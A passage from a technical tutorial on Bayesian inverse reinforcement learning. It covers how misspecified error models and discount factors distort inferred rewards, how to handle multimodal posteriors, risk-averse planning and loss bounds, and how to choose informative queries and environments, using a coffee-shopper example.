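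Lapses can mislead the observer even when the shopper lapses only one time in ten and still takes the best action most often. The results for softmax choice don't cover this case, because they require a reward that reproduces her policy exactly, and "v minus the price" isn't flexible enough. Suppose v is 9, and nine offers in ten are at 2 while the rest are at 8. She accepts 95% of the offers at 2 and 84% of those at 8. An observer who fits softmax choice with beta at 2 to a long record will estimate v at 7.8 and conclude that she shouldn't buy at 8, although she usually does. More data would only make the observer more certain of 7.8. The estimate is too low because softmax choice makes refusals at 2 extremely unlikely when v is 9, and only a lower v makes them more likely.

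A wrong beta can do damage for the same reason. If the shopper buys on 73% of days at a price of 5, v is 5.5 if beta is 2 and 6 if beta is 1. She should buy at 5 in either case, but at 5.8 she should buy only if v is 6. In Skalse and Abate's result, the observer can make up for the wrong beta by rescaling the whole reward, which is impossible here because the price fixes the scale.

The discount factor, gamma, can matter much more. In the two-state shop, where the shopper can store one jar, her choices show that buying beats waiting by 1 and drinking beats keeping by 1.9. Suppose the observer sets the rewards for waiting and keeping to 0 and works out the rewards for buying and drinking. The true gamma is 0.9.

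| Assumed gamma | Inferred cost of buying a jar | Inferred value of drinking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 16.1 | 19.0 |
| 0.99 | 88.1 | 91.0 |

Every row reproduces her behaviour exactly, so a posterior predictive check can't reveal the wrong gamma. The differences between the rows' rewards matter once someone uses them with a different gamma. An assistant that took the rewards from the last row and planned with the correct gamma of 0.9 would never buy coffee for her.

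Knowing more about the reward reduces the error. If the observer knows that a jar costs her 7.1 and assumes a gamma of 0.95, the purchases imply that drinking is worth 9.5, which is close to the truth. The model also predicts that she drinks a stored jar 95% of the time, but she actually does so 98% of the time, so a long record would reveal the mistake.

### Small errors with large effects

The 2022 results only classify two rewards as equivalent or different, so they don't measure the size of an error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between rewards. The paper removes the differences that potential shaping and redistribution can produce, rescales both rewards to length 1, and halves the distance that remains. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact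 opposites.

They proved that an arbitrarily small error in gamma or in the transition rule can lead to a distance of at least 0.5 if the agent's actions affect what happens next. Potential shaping helps to explain why, because it leaves behaviour unchanged for only one value of gamma. If the observer's gamma is wrong by 0.001 and the potential of a state is 10,000, the two shaping terms differ by 10, which may be more than everything the agent cares about.

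They also proved that no model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with the reward is safe against small errors in the observed policy. Nearly indifferent agents are enough to show this. If beta is 2, someone who gains 0.001 from buying buys 50.05% of the time, and someone who loses 0.001 buys 49.95% of the time, so their policies are almost identical although their rewards are opposite. Mistaking one person for the other does little harm if the observer knows the scale of the reward, because the agent has little to gain or lose. But the distance measure ignores scale, so this mistake gets the largest possible error.

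Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They study the single best-fitting reward instead of a posterior, and measure the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true action probabilities and the assumed ones.

Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result for continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any record, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person's action probabilities differ from the model's only in a tiny region around each action in the record. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because the bias would have to match the record exactly.

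Their positive result is a bound:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The divergence here is averaged over the states the person visits. The bound requires a unique best-fitting reward and *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of every action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least c everywhere. This must hold for both the true and the assumed behaviour.

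Strong log-concavity also rules out separate modes if the prior is uniform, so the guarantee doesn't apply to lapses or to the bus trip. Hong and colleagues give a similar example, a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is best if the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

Even where the condition holds, the bound can be very loose. For a softmax shopper with beta of 2, values of v from 0 to 10 and prices of 2 and 8, c is about 0.00000045, so the bound multiplies the divergence by more than 4 million. The divergence can also be large when the true and assumed choice probabilities are close. In the example where the observer estimated v at 7.8 instead of 9, the probabilities of buying differed by at most 5 percentage points, but the average divergence was 0.45 because softmax choice makes a refusal at a price of 2 almost impossible.

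The experiments are more informative than the bound. In three grids, a simulated person could walk past lava to a goal with an unknown reward or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Hong and colleagues made the person underestimate this risk or care too little about the future, then inferred the goal's reward as if the person were noisily optimal. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the divergence.

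They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad. They also trained a model to imitate 10 people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy. The closer the assumed model came to the imitated behaviour, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

Each of these experiments had only one unknown reward parameter, so there were few ways for very different rewards to explain the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate, by contrast, allow almost any reward and look for the worst case. They also object that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong log-concavity holds. But Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may weaken their own results, if the true reward is still included. Small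 modelling errors are therefore most likely to cause only small errors in the inferred reward when the reward has few parameters, the data identify them, and the posterior has one mode for every plausible error model.

### The checks in order

1. Start at least four chains from widely spread rewards, and more if some modes may be hard to reach.
2. Sort the chains into groups by pairwise R-hat, for predicted choices as well as reward parameters, and require a value below 1.01 within each group.
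3. Estimate the mass of each mode instead of counting chains.
4. Run the whole procedure on simulated agents, and look separately at records that resemble the real one.
5. Simulate new records from each mode and compare them with the real one, especially its largest mistakes and their timing.
6. Repeat the inference with other plausible error models, discount factors and transition rules. Keep any mode that appears under a model that fits.
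7. If no model fits, revise the models before drawing conclusions about the reward.

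## Reading the modes and deciding how to act

A posterior may still have two modes after the samples have passed every check. The modes may be rival hypotheses about one agent, duplicates of a single hypothesis, or a sign that the record mixes several agents. The observer needs to know which before acting.

### Grouping samples by the policies they imply

The simplest test is to compare the best policies under each mode. For each sampled reward, the observer works out the best policy in the environment where someone will use the reward, then groups the samples that share a policy. This doesn't require planning for every sample. For each policy they find, Choi and Kim store the linear inequalities that define the rewards for which it is optimal, and they plan again only when a new reward satisfies none of the stored sets. They used this method to speed up a search for the MAP estimate, but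 it works equally well for grouping samples.

Whether two modes fall into the same group can depend on the environment. If a jar costs 4, the shopper's two modes fall into different groups. If it costs 0.5, she should buy it under either mode, so an assistant doesn't need to know which is right. In the two-state shop, the coffee drinker and the person who enjoys shopping fall into the same group when gamma is 0.9, but into different groups when it is 0.5.

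The observer should add up the probabilities of duplicates before comparing hypotheses. If one hypothesis has a probability of 0.4 and another appears as two duplicates with 0.3 each, the second is more probable, at 0.6, unless the prior counted it twice by accident.

Grouping by policy can also split a single mode. At a price of 4, values of 3.9 and 4.1 imply opposite decisions, but a wrong decision loses only 0.1. The observer should therefore record the loss from following one group's policy when the true value lies in another group. For the shopper's two modes, the loss is 3 for a wrong purchase and 5 for a wrong refusal.

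| What the modes are | How to recognise them | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rival hypotheses about one agent | They imply different policies, and each explains the whole record tolerably well | Keep both, with their probabilities |
| Duplicates | They imply the same policy wherever someone will use the reward | Add their probabilities |
| Several agents | Each explains some trajectories well and treats the others as strings of mistakes | Fit a model with several rewards |

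### When the record mixes several people

Suppose a shop's records show five purchases of a jar at 8 on one loyalty card and five refusals at 2 on another. If both cards belong to the shopper who makes a tenth of her choices at random, about half of these choices were lapses. If the cards belong to two people, one may value a jar at about 9 and the other at about 1, and no lapses are needed to explain the record. With a uniform prior from 0 to 10 for each value, the record is about 130,000 times as probable under two separate values as under a single shared one. With only one choice on each card, the ratio is 2.6, so a short record can't show how many people there were.

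In 2012, Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, extended Bayesian IRL to mixed records. Their method sorts trajectories, such as separate trips by car, into groups with a reward function each. It doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. It repeats two steps:

1. Reconsider the group of each trajectory. The prior probability of joining an existing group is proportional to the number of other trajectories in it, and that of starting a new group is proportional to a constant c. The method weighs this prior against how well each group's reward explains the trajectory.
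2. Move each group's reward a short distance by MCMC, using the gradient of the posterior.

Suppose there are already ten trajectories, seven in one group and three in another, and c is 1. The next trajectory, before the observer looks at it, has a probability of 7/11 of joining the larger group, 3/11 of joining the smaller one and 1/11 of starting its own.

Choi and Kim tested the method on a simulated highway with three kinds of driver. It found 3.1 or 3.3 groups on average, depending on the prior. Policies planned with its rewards did worse than the best policies by about 0.35 on average, compared with 0.52 when a reward was inferred from each trajectory separately. An older clustering method, limited to the true number of groups, found only 2.2 on average, and its policies did worse than the best by 4.53.

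Sorting trajectories works only if the agents behave differently enough. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, built a similar sampler and tested it on a grid of coloured objects. One simulated expert liked red and avoided blue, and another liked blue and avoided red. After 300 rounds, the sampler was still stuck in a mode with three groups, but after 500 it had sorted all 20 trajectories correctly. When they added an expert who liked black and avoided green, the sampler scored only 0.48 to 0.58 on an index where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance, because the experts' routes overlapped too much. One of the grids had no blue objects, for example, so the expert who liked blue just avoided red.

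Even a perfect grouping doesn't guarantee the right rewards. In the test with two experts, the average distance between the true and inferred reward weights was 1.36, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1.41 means unrelated. Models with several rewards also have duplicate modes, because three groups, for example, can be numbered in six equivalent ways.

An answer is more useful when the modes describe one person than when they describe several. If a shopper values a jar at either 1 or 9, the assistant can ask her once and use the answer on later visits. But if half of all customers value it at 1 and half at 9, the assistant has to ask each new customer. The same is true of annotators who really do want different things.

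### The mean or the highest peak

Most planning software needs a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir, who preferred the mean to the MAP estimate, proved that the best policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss. The proof has three steps:

1. In a given environment, the expected total reward of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. Its average over the posterior is therefore the same as its value under the mean reward.
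2. The best policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest average value.
3. The loss under each reward is the best achievable value minus the policy's value. The best achievable value doesn't depend on which policy the observer picks, so the policy with the highest average value also has the lowest average loss.

This holds when the observer adds up the losses from different starting states. Ramachandran and Amir also state the result for other ways of combining the losses, but it can fail for those. Under the Euclidean norm, two losses of 1 under the same reward count as 1.41 instead of 2. A policy that concentrates its losses under one reward can then have a lower expected loss, even if its average value is slightly lower.

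In 2011, Choi and Kim gave an example in which the posterior mean reward leads to a policy that contradicts the demonstrations. Five states form a chain, and the discount factor gamma is 0.9. The agent can advance, which moves it right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, or return to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost and 0 in between. The best policy is to advance in every state, and the demonstrations follow this policy.

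The observer knows the three zero rewards and has to infer the other two, each between 0 and 1. Even with bell-shaped priors centred on the true values, the best policy for the posterior mean returns in the leftmost state instead of advancing. With uniform priors, it returns in the two leftmost states. The best policy for the MAP estimate advances in every state under both priors.

This mistake roughly halves the agent's total reward. An agent that keeps returning to the leftmost state collects 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.0, while one that always advances collects about 2.1 from the same start. The mean goes wrong because few rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly. If the agent stays put when a move would take it off the end of the chain, advancing is best everywhere only when the left reward is less than about 26% of the right one. Only 13% of the possible reward pairs meet this condition. The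 softmax choice model gives the other pairs some probability, which pulls the mean out of the region that fits.

The theorem and the example are both correct. The theorem concerns average loss under a given posterior in a fixed environment. If the observer believes that posterior, including the chance that the demonstrator erred, returning in the leftmost state has the lower average loss. The example concerns agreement with the demonstrations, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. An observer who finds the mean's policy absurd probably thinks the demonstrator errs less often than the error model implies, and should raise beta. With a high enough beta, almost all of the posterior probability is on rewards for which advancing is best. Advancing is then best for the mean too, because a policy that is optimal for each of several rewards is also optimal for their average.

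In the bus trip example, the clash remains even if the shopper never errs. She boards the bus either to sell her jar, because v is below 1, or to buy another, because v is above 9. If both are equally likely, the mean is 5, and the best policy for someone with that value is to stay at home, which contradicts the observation that she boarded the bus. Staying at home is still a good choice for an assistant who has to run the errand without knowing whether to buy or sell, since choosing at random would lose 4 on average.

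Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on large grids with between 36 and 256 reward parameters. When both methods used the prior that had generated the true rewards, the MAP estimate led to smaller losses in all four settings. According to the theorem, the exact mean can't do worse on average if the prior and error model are right. However, the error model didn't match the demonstrators, who were optimal, because the softmax likelihood allowed for mistakes. The chains may also have been too short to estimate the mean accurately.

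The MAP estimate can also mislead when there are several modes, because the highest mode may not contain the most probability. If one of two modes is twice as high as the other but only a fifth as wide, it contains the MAP estimate but only about 29% of the probability.

Neither summary reliably predicts behaviour. Suppose v is equally likely to be 1 or 9, and the shopper chooses at random one time in ten and otherwise by softmax with beta at 2. The probability that she buys at a price of 4 is about 50%, but an observer who plugs in the mean value of 5 would predict 84%.

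### What it is worth to find out

Acting on the mean reward works well when a compromise is available. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe an assistant booking a flight for Alice. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually picked cheap ones. Either an hour matters nine times as much to her as a dollar, or the reverse. The mean reward weighs them equally and favours the 5-hour flight for $2, which is nearly the best choice if she cares more about money and far from the worst if she cares more about time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would still have the assistant check with her before booking.

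A single jar of coffee at 4 allows no such compromise. The table shows what the shopper gains under each option.

| Option | If v is 9 | If v is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the jar for her | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Don't buy it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn v first, then decide | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Leave the choice to her | 4.75 | −0.16 | 2.3 |

An assistant that uses the mean buys the jar, which is better on average than not buying, as the theorem implies. Learning v first would be worth another 1.5, or nothing if the assistant already knew that v was 5. The theorem does not capture this difference because it covers only comparisons between policies that the assistant fixes in advance.

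The value of learning v before deciding depends on the price and on the probability of each mode. If the modes are equally probable, the value peaks at 2 when the price is 5, where the assistant has no reason to prefer either choice, and falls to 0.5 at a price of 2. It is zero at prices below 1 or above 9, because the best choice is then the same under both modes. If the high mode has a probability of 95%, learning v before buying at 4 is worth only 0.15. An assistant that wrongly treated the modes as equally probable might pay ten times what the answer is worth.

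### Planning for bad outcomes

If the assistant can't find out which reward is correct, it may still try to avoid large losses. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) use two measures of risk from finance in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. The *value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the highest return that a policy reaches with probability at least α. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return in the worst 1 − α of cases.

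A mode with little probability may not affect VaR. Suppose v is 9 with probability 0.97 and 1 with probability 0.03. Buying at 4 then has a VaR of 5 at the 95% level, the same as if v were certain to be 9. The worst 5% of cases consists of 3% in which she loses 3 and 2% in which she gains 5, so the CVaR is only 0.2.

Brown and colleagues choose the policy with the highest value of

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

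where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the average matters. With equal modes at 1 and 9, buying at 4 has an average of 1 and a CVaR of −3, so it scores 4λ − 3. The assistant should buy only if λ is above 0.75. In a small, known environment, a standard linear program finds the best policy for any λ, while optimising VaR directly is computationally intractable in general. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and actions.

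In one example, a factory can replace a machine's parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. The policy with the best average never replaces parts, while the policy with the best CVaR at the 99% level always replaces them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Planning only for bad outcomes can produce absurd policies, such as a self-driving car never merging onto a busy motorway.

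### Bad compared with what?

Planning with the mean reward gives the same policy for all equivalent rewards, but risk-averse planning can depend on which one the observer writes down. So far, refusing has earned the shopper 0 and buying has earned her v − 4. We could instead give buying a reward of 0 and refusing a reward of 4 − v. For every v, the gap between buying and refusing is the same as before, so her behaviour is too. But now buying always earns 0, while refusing earns 3 if v is 1 and −5 if v is 9. An assistant that guards against the worst case would refuse under the original rewards and buy under the new ones.

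Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out this problem and conclude that rewards need a reference point. Their robot treats its designer's reward function as evidence of what she wanted in the environments she had in mind, rather than taking it literally. In their example, she thought of dirt, grass and a target, but not of lava. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the posterior is very uncertain about lava's reward. The robot plans for the worst reward function in a sample from this posterior, and it avoids lava more reliably than a robot that follows the written reward.

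They tried three reference points: the robot's starting state, the terrain it would typically cross in the designer's tests, and the rewards available on other possible paths. Typical terrain worked best, probably because the new environments resembled the old ones. With this reference, a robot in doubt falls back on what it would have done in the tests.

Brown and colleagues can use the demonstrator as the reference for judging a policy. In one grid, a single demonstration shows that red squares are worse than white ones but not by how much. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward takes a shortcut through red squares. A policy chosen to guard against doing worse than the demonstrator avoids red entirely, while one chosen to guard against low total reward crosses a red square, because white squares may carry penalties too and the detour is long.

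A cautious robot avoids good surprises along with bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. They expect that the robot will also need to ask its designer follow-up questions.

### Bounding the loss of a policy

Someone may already have a policy and want to know how bad it could be. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a bound from posterior samples:

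1. For each sampled reward, work out the best achievable value and subtract the policy's value. The difference is the policy's loss if that reward is the true one.
2. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
3. Take the loss at the chosen level, such as 95%, and move a little further up the list to allow for sampling error.

With 1,000 samples, the estimated 95% level is the 950th smallest loss. To be 95% confident that the true level is no higher than the value used, the observer uses the 961st smallest instead. This margin assumes independent samples. MCMC samples are correlated with their neighbours, so they need a wider margin.

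On random 9-by-9 grids, the bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, compared with 142.59 for an earlier theoretical bound. The earlier method would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound. The true loss still fell within the new bound about 98% of the time. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses bounds of this kind to judge whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations.

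Brown and Niekum also used the bound to rank three driving policies after one demonstration of safe driving. It correctly ranked a policy that never crashed first, one that ignored other cars second and one that tried to hit them last. A bound based on the worst possible reward, however improbable, ranked the safe policy last. The safe policy preferred the right lane, while the demonstrator had used all the lanes. Since cars spend more time in lanes than in collisions, lane use counted as the biggest difference under the worst-case bound.

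The bound can be wrong if the posterior is wrong. Brown and Niekum set beta to 50 when a fifth of the demonstrator's steps were random, and the bound often fell below the true loss. Missing a mode can be worse. If every chain is in the shopper's high mode, buying at 4 has a loss of 0 in every sample, so the bound is also 0, even though she may lose 3.

### Does caution help?

Brown and colleagues evaluated their cautious policies under the posterior, so their results show how much average return those policies give up, but not whether caution helps when the posterior is wrong. Bajgar and colleagues also scored policies under the true reward. On the 100 random grids from their calibration test, they planned once with the mean reward and once to maximise CVaR over the worst 10% of cases. They then used ValueWalk's samples to measure each policy's average return and its return in the worst 10%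 of cases. A random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100, though returns under other rewards can exceed 100.

| Inference method and plan | Return under the true reward | Average return over the posterior | Return in the worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Q-based variational IRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
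| Q-based variational IRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Caution made almost no difference to the true return with ValueWalk's accurate posterior. It lowered the return by about 4 points with Q-based variational IRL and barely improved the worst cases. It raised the return from worse than random to 36.7 with AVRIL, whose posterior was far too narrow. Caution was most useful where the inference was poor, but better inference helped much more, since even ValueWalk's ordinary plan had twice the return of AVRIL's cautious one.

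In the last row, a cautious planner would reject the best policy for the true reward. That policy looks dangerous under the posterior because it crosses squares that the demonstrations never visited.

### Leaving the choice to the person

An assistant can often avoid the gamble by letting the person decide. If the shopper chooses for herself at a price of 4, making one choice in ten at random, she gains 2.3 on average. This is more than twice what she gains if the assistant buys for her, and close to the 2.5 available to someone who knows v. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) points out that a system that acts for someone has to be more risk-averse than one that gives advice, because the person can ignore bad advice. Letting the shopper decide works well if her lapses are random, but less well if she reliably gives in to temptation.

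When the person isn't available, the assistant can favour actions that it can undo. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measure how much an action closes off by comparing it with doing nothing:

impact = average over the posterior of max(Q(do nothing) − Q(action), 0)

The assistant subtracts a multiple of this impact from an action's Q-value just before acting, so it can start a plan and pause at the step that would do lasting harm. Buying the jar at 4 has an impact of 1.5, because the shopper loses 3 if v is 1 and nothing if v is 9. If the shop takes jars back for a fee of 0.5, the impact falls to 0.25. She then gains 2.25 on average if the assistant buys now and asks later, provided she answers before the refund expires.

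Demonstrations may not show an assistant that it should ask, because an expert who already knows the answer never asks. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, illustrate this with two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. The expert knows where the gold is and always opens that door. An imitator who doesn't know sees the expert open each door half the time, and if it does the same, it loses 45 on average (before discounting). Listening at the doors first carries a penalty of 1 and, if it always reveals the tiger, leaves a gain of 9. But the expert never listens, so its behaviour gives no information about the penalty for listening. Vuorio and colleagues therefore supply that penalty as a separate prior, and the assistant weighs it against the expected gain from finding out.

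## Collecting evidence that separates the hypotheses

An assistant that can't tell which of two modes is right may find out by watching the person make another choice. This works only if the two modes predict different actions. Suppose v, the value of a jar to the shopper, is equally likely to be 1 or 9. She makes one choice in ten at random and otherwise chooses by softmax with beta = 2.

An offer at 5 separates the two values well. She refuses with probability 0.95 if v is 1 and 0.05 if v is 9, so a refusal favours the low value by about 19 to 1. A purchase favours the high value by the same factor. An offer at 11 barely separates them, because she refuses with probability 0.95 if v is 1 and 0.93 if v is 9. Even a purchase at 11 would favour the high value by only 1.3 to 1, since it would probably be a lapse.

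Because she lapses, no single choice can favour either value by more than 19 to 1. Two refusals at 5 favour the low value by about 360 to 1. But in about one case in ten, her two answers contradict each other and the observer's odds return to what they were before she answered.

### Expected information gain

The *entropy* of a distribution measures uncertainty in bits. It is −Σ p × log2(p), where the sum runs over the hypotheses and p is the probability of each. Two equally probable modes have an entropy of 1 bit. The *expected information gain* of a query is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

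gain(query) = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

After an offer at 5, one value has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05, whatever she does. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, a gain of 0.71 bits. Any price from 3 to 7 gives a gain of at least 0.68 bits, while an offer at 11 gives less than 0.001 bits.

The answer to a query can be hard to predict and still be uninformative. If the observer offers the shopper two identical jars at the same price, her choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the observer learns nothing about v from it.

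### Asking where a mistake would be costly

Information is useful to an assistant only if it can change a decision. If the assistant buys a jar at 4 without asking, the shopper gains 1 on average. If it first sees her response to an offer at 5 and uses that to decide whether to buy, she gains 2.3 on average, so seeing her response is worth 1.3. Her response to an offer at 11 is worth nothing, because the assistant would buy either way. If the assistant only buys jars at 0.5, her response to the offer at 5 still provides 0.71 bits but is worth nothing.

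Calculating this value exactly is expensive in a large problem, because the observer has to update the posterior and plan again for every possible answer. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a cheaper rule called ActiveVaR:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior and find the best policy for the MAP estimate.
2. For each state, estimate a high percentile of this policy's loss from there, such as the 95th, in the way that Brown and Niekum bound the loss of a whole policy.
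3. Ask the person what to do in the state where this figure is highest.
4. Add the answer to the record and repeat until the highest figure falls below a chosen threshold.

The last step gives the observer a meaningful stopping criterion, which rules based on uncertainty alone lack. In one small grid, Brown and colleagues compared ActiveVaR with a 2009 rule from Lopes and colleagues that queries the state where the expert's policy is most uncertain. The older rule chose states beside a blue square for two of its queries, although an agent starting there couldn't avoid blue. ActiveVaR chose a state beside a yellow square for its second query, where the answer could change the route. ActiveVaR also reduced the loss faster on larger random grids.

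The mistake with the largest loss isn't always the easiest to detect. Suppose the MAP estimate of v is 9 and the observer can make offers at whole-number prices from 2 to 8. Buying at 8 would lose the most if v were 1, so an observer who follows ActiveVaR offers a jar at that price. But a shopper who values a jar at 9 refuses at 8 about 16% of the time, so a refusal favours the low value by only 6 to 1. The expected information gain is 0.53 bits instead of 0.71.

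In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) give a case where ActiveVaR queries the wrong state. In the first of two states, one action earns 2 and the other −2. Both lead to the second state, where one action earns 10 and the other −10. The observer doesn't know which action is which in either state. With gamma at 0.9, the possible loss is 11 from the first state and 10 from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, that query reduces the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while querying the second state would reduce it to 1.

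### A guarantee for active learning

Bajgar and colleagues wanted a policy that is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that its regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Choosing the query that provides the most information about the policy's regret can fail to produce such a policy. Suppose the learner picks an action worth 0, and two other actions are worth 50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The regret is certain to be 50, so no query can provide information about it, even though the learner is certainly making a mistake.

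Their method, PAC-EIG, instead compares the learner's action in each state with every alternative. The alternative may be no better, slightly better or much better, and the method chooses the query with the highest expected information gain about these comparisons. While no policy meets the PAC condition, some state is guaranteed to provide a gain of at least

δ × (1 − exp(−beta × (1 − gamma) × ε))² / (4 × A² × (A − 1)³ × S)

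where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The proof relies on the learner always picking the action most likely to be best. If no policy is reliable yet, there must be a state where this action has a fair chance of being best but also some chance of being much worse than another. An expert would act differently in the two cases, so watching one is informative. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the process must end.

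The resulting limit on the number of queries is very loose. For a 10-by-10 grid with five actions, beta at 4, gamma at 0.9, and ε and δ both at 0.1, it is about 9 trillion. In experiments with these settings, a version that weights each state by how often the learner visits it met the condition within 50 queries. The theorem is useful in practice because it guarantees that learning can't get stuck if the posterior is accurate and beta is right.

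An earlier rule, which Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023, queries wherever the expert's action is least predictable. It got stuck when Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a grid with a "jail", a square that the agent can't leave whatever it does. An expert in the jail acts at random, so the rule selected the jail for every query, which gave no useful information. PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs, as did a method that maximises information about the reward itself.

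The weighted version of PAC-EIG had a clear advantage when the agent could start in only two of the 100 squares, which made much of the grid irrelevant. The unweighted version did about as well as ActiveVaR. In an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched both new methods, despite its known flaw.

### When the posterior is wrong

All these rules use the posterior to predict what each query would reveal, so if a mode is missing, they can undervalue the query that would reveal it. If every sampled value of v is near 9, all the samples predict that the shopper will buy at 5, so the calculated gain from that offer is close to zero. The observer will instead make offers near 9 to locate the high mode more precisely. If v is actually 1, the shopper will refuse these offers, but the observer can explain the refusals by lowering the estimate slightly. The observer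 can guard against this with little effort by making a few offers at random prices, since a refusal at 5, for example, would have a probability of only 0.05 under the high mode.

A posterior that is too narrow has a similar effect. Bajgar and colleagues compared three inference methods on random grids, choosing up to 30 queries by their expected information about the reward. Each query showed the learner five steps of expert behaviour. Q-based variational IRL learned almost as fast as ValueWalk, the reference sampler. AVRIL, whose intervals had been far too narrow in the calibration test, stopped improving after 10 queries. In Lunar Lander, Q-based variational IRL learned much faster with queries chosen by either information or risk than with random ones.

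### New environments

Sometimes no query in the person's usual surroundings is informative. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a maze with three goal squares and some lava. The expert always walks to the nearest goal, so repeated demonstrations in the same maze never reveal the other two. They changed the maze after each demonstration and located all three goals and most of the lava in three rounds.

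They choose each new environment by a worst-case rule. The observer finds the policy with the lowest expected regret over the posterior in each candidate environment, then picks the environment where that regret is highest. If each price is an environment and the shopper's two values are equally probable, the expected regret is (p − 1) / 2 for buying at price p and (9 − p) / 2 for refusing. The smaller of the two is largest at a price of 5, where it is 2, so this rule picks the same offer as expected information gain.

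The rule avoids impossible mazes because no policy does well in them, so regret is close to zero. It also ignores rewards in places that no good policy would visit. If the highest regret falls to zero, the best policy for the mean reward is optimal in every candidate environment.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a guarantee. They assume that the reward is linear in its parameters and measure how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment responds to a change in them. The observer first tries every available environment in turn, because a rough estimate can't show which are informative. After that, the observer picks the environment with the highest value of

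max over directions u of (information the environment adds along u) / (information already collected along u)

A direction is a way of changing several reward parameters together, such as raising the value of coffee while lowering the dislike of paying. After n rounds, the inferred reward's worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with to learn an equally transferable reward.

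New environments are most useful for separating rewards that differ by potential shaping. If the two-state shop started taking the money without handing over a jar, and the shopper knew this, a coffee drinker who lapses one time in ten would pay with probability 0.05, and someone who enjoys shopping would pay with probability 0.93. Seeing the shopper pay once would favour the hypothesis that they enjoy shopping by 19 to 1.

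Some ambiguity remains if no available environment makes the expert's behaviour depend on a particular direction. More demonstrations don't resolve it, and the inferred reward may fail in an environment outside the set. The guarantee also assumes a known noise level, and assuming the wrong level adds an error that grows with the expert's suboptimality. Villin and colleagues fit a single estimate using a loss that is convex in the parameters, so their method is designed for ridges. An observer whose posterior has two separate modes would do better with the rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which averages over posterior samples from every mode.

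### Agents of different skill

An imperfect agent's choices can set the upper limit that a perfect agent's choices do not, if both agents have the same reward and the observer knows the imperfect agent's maximum loss.

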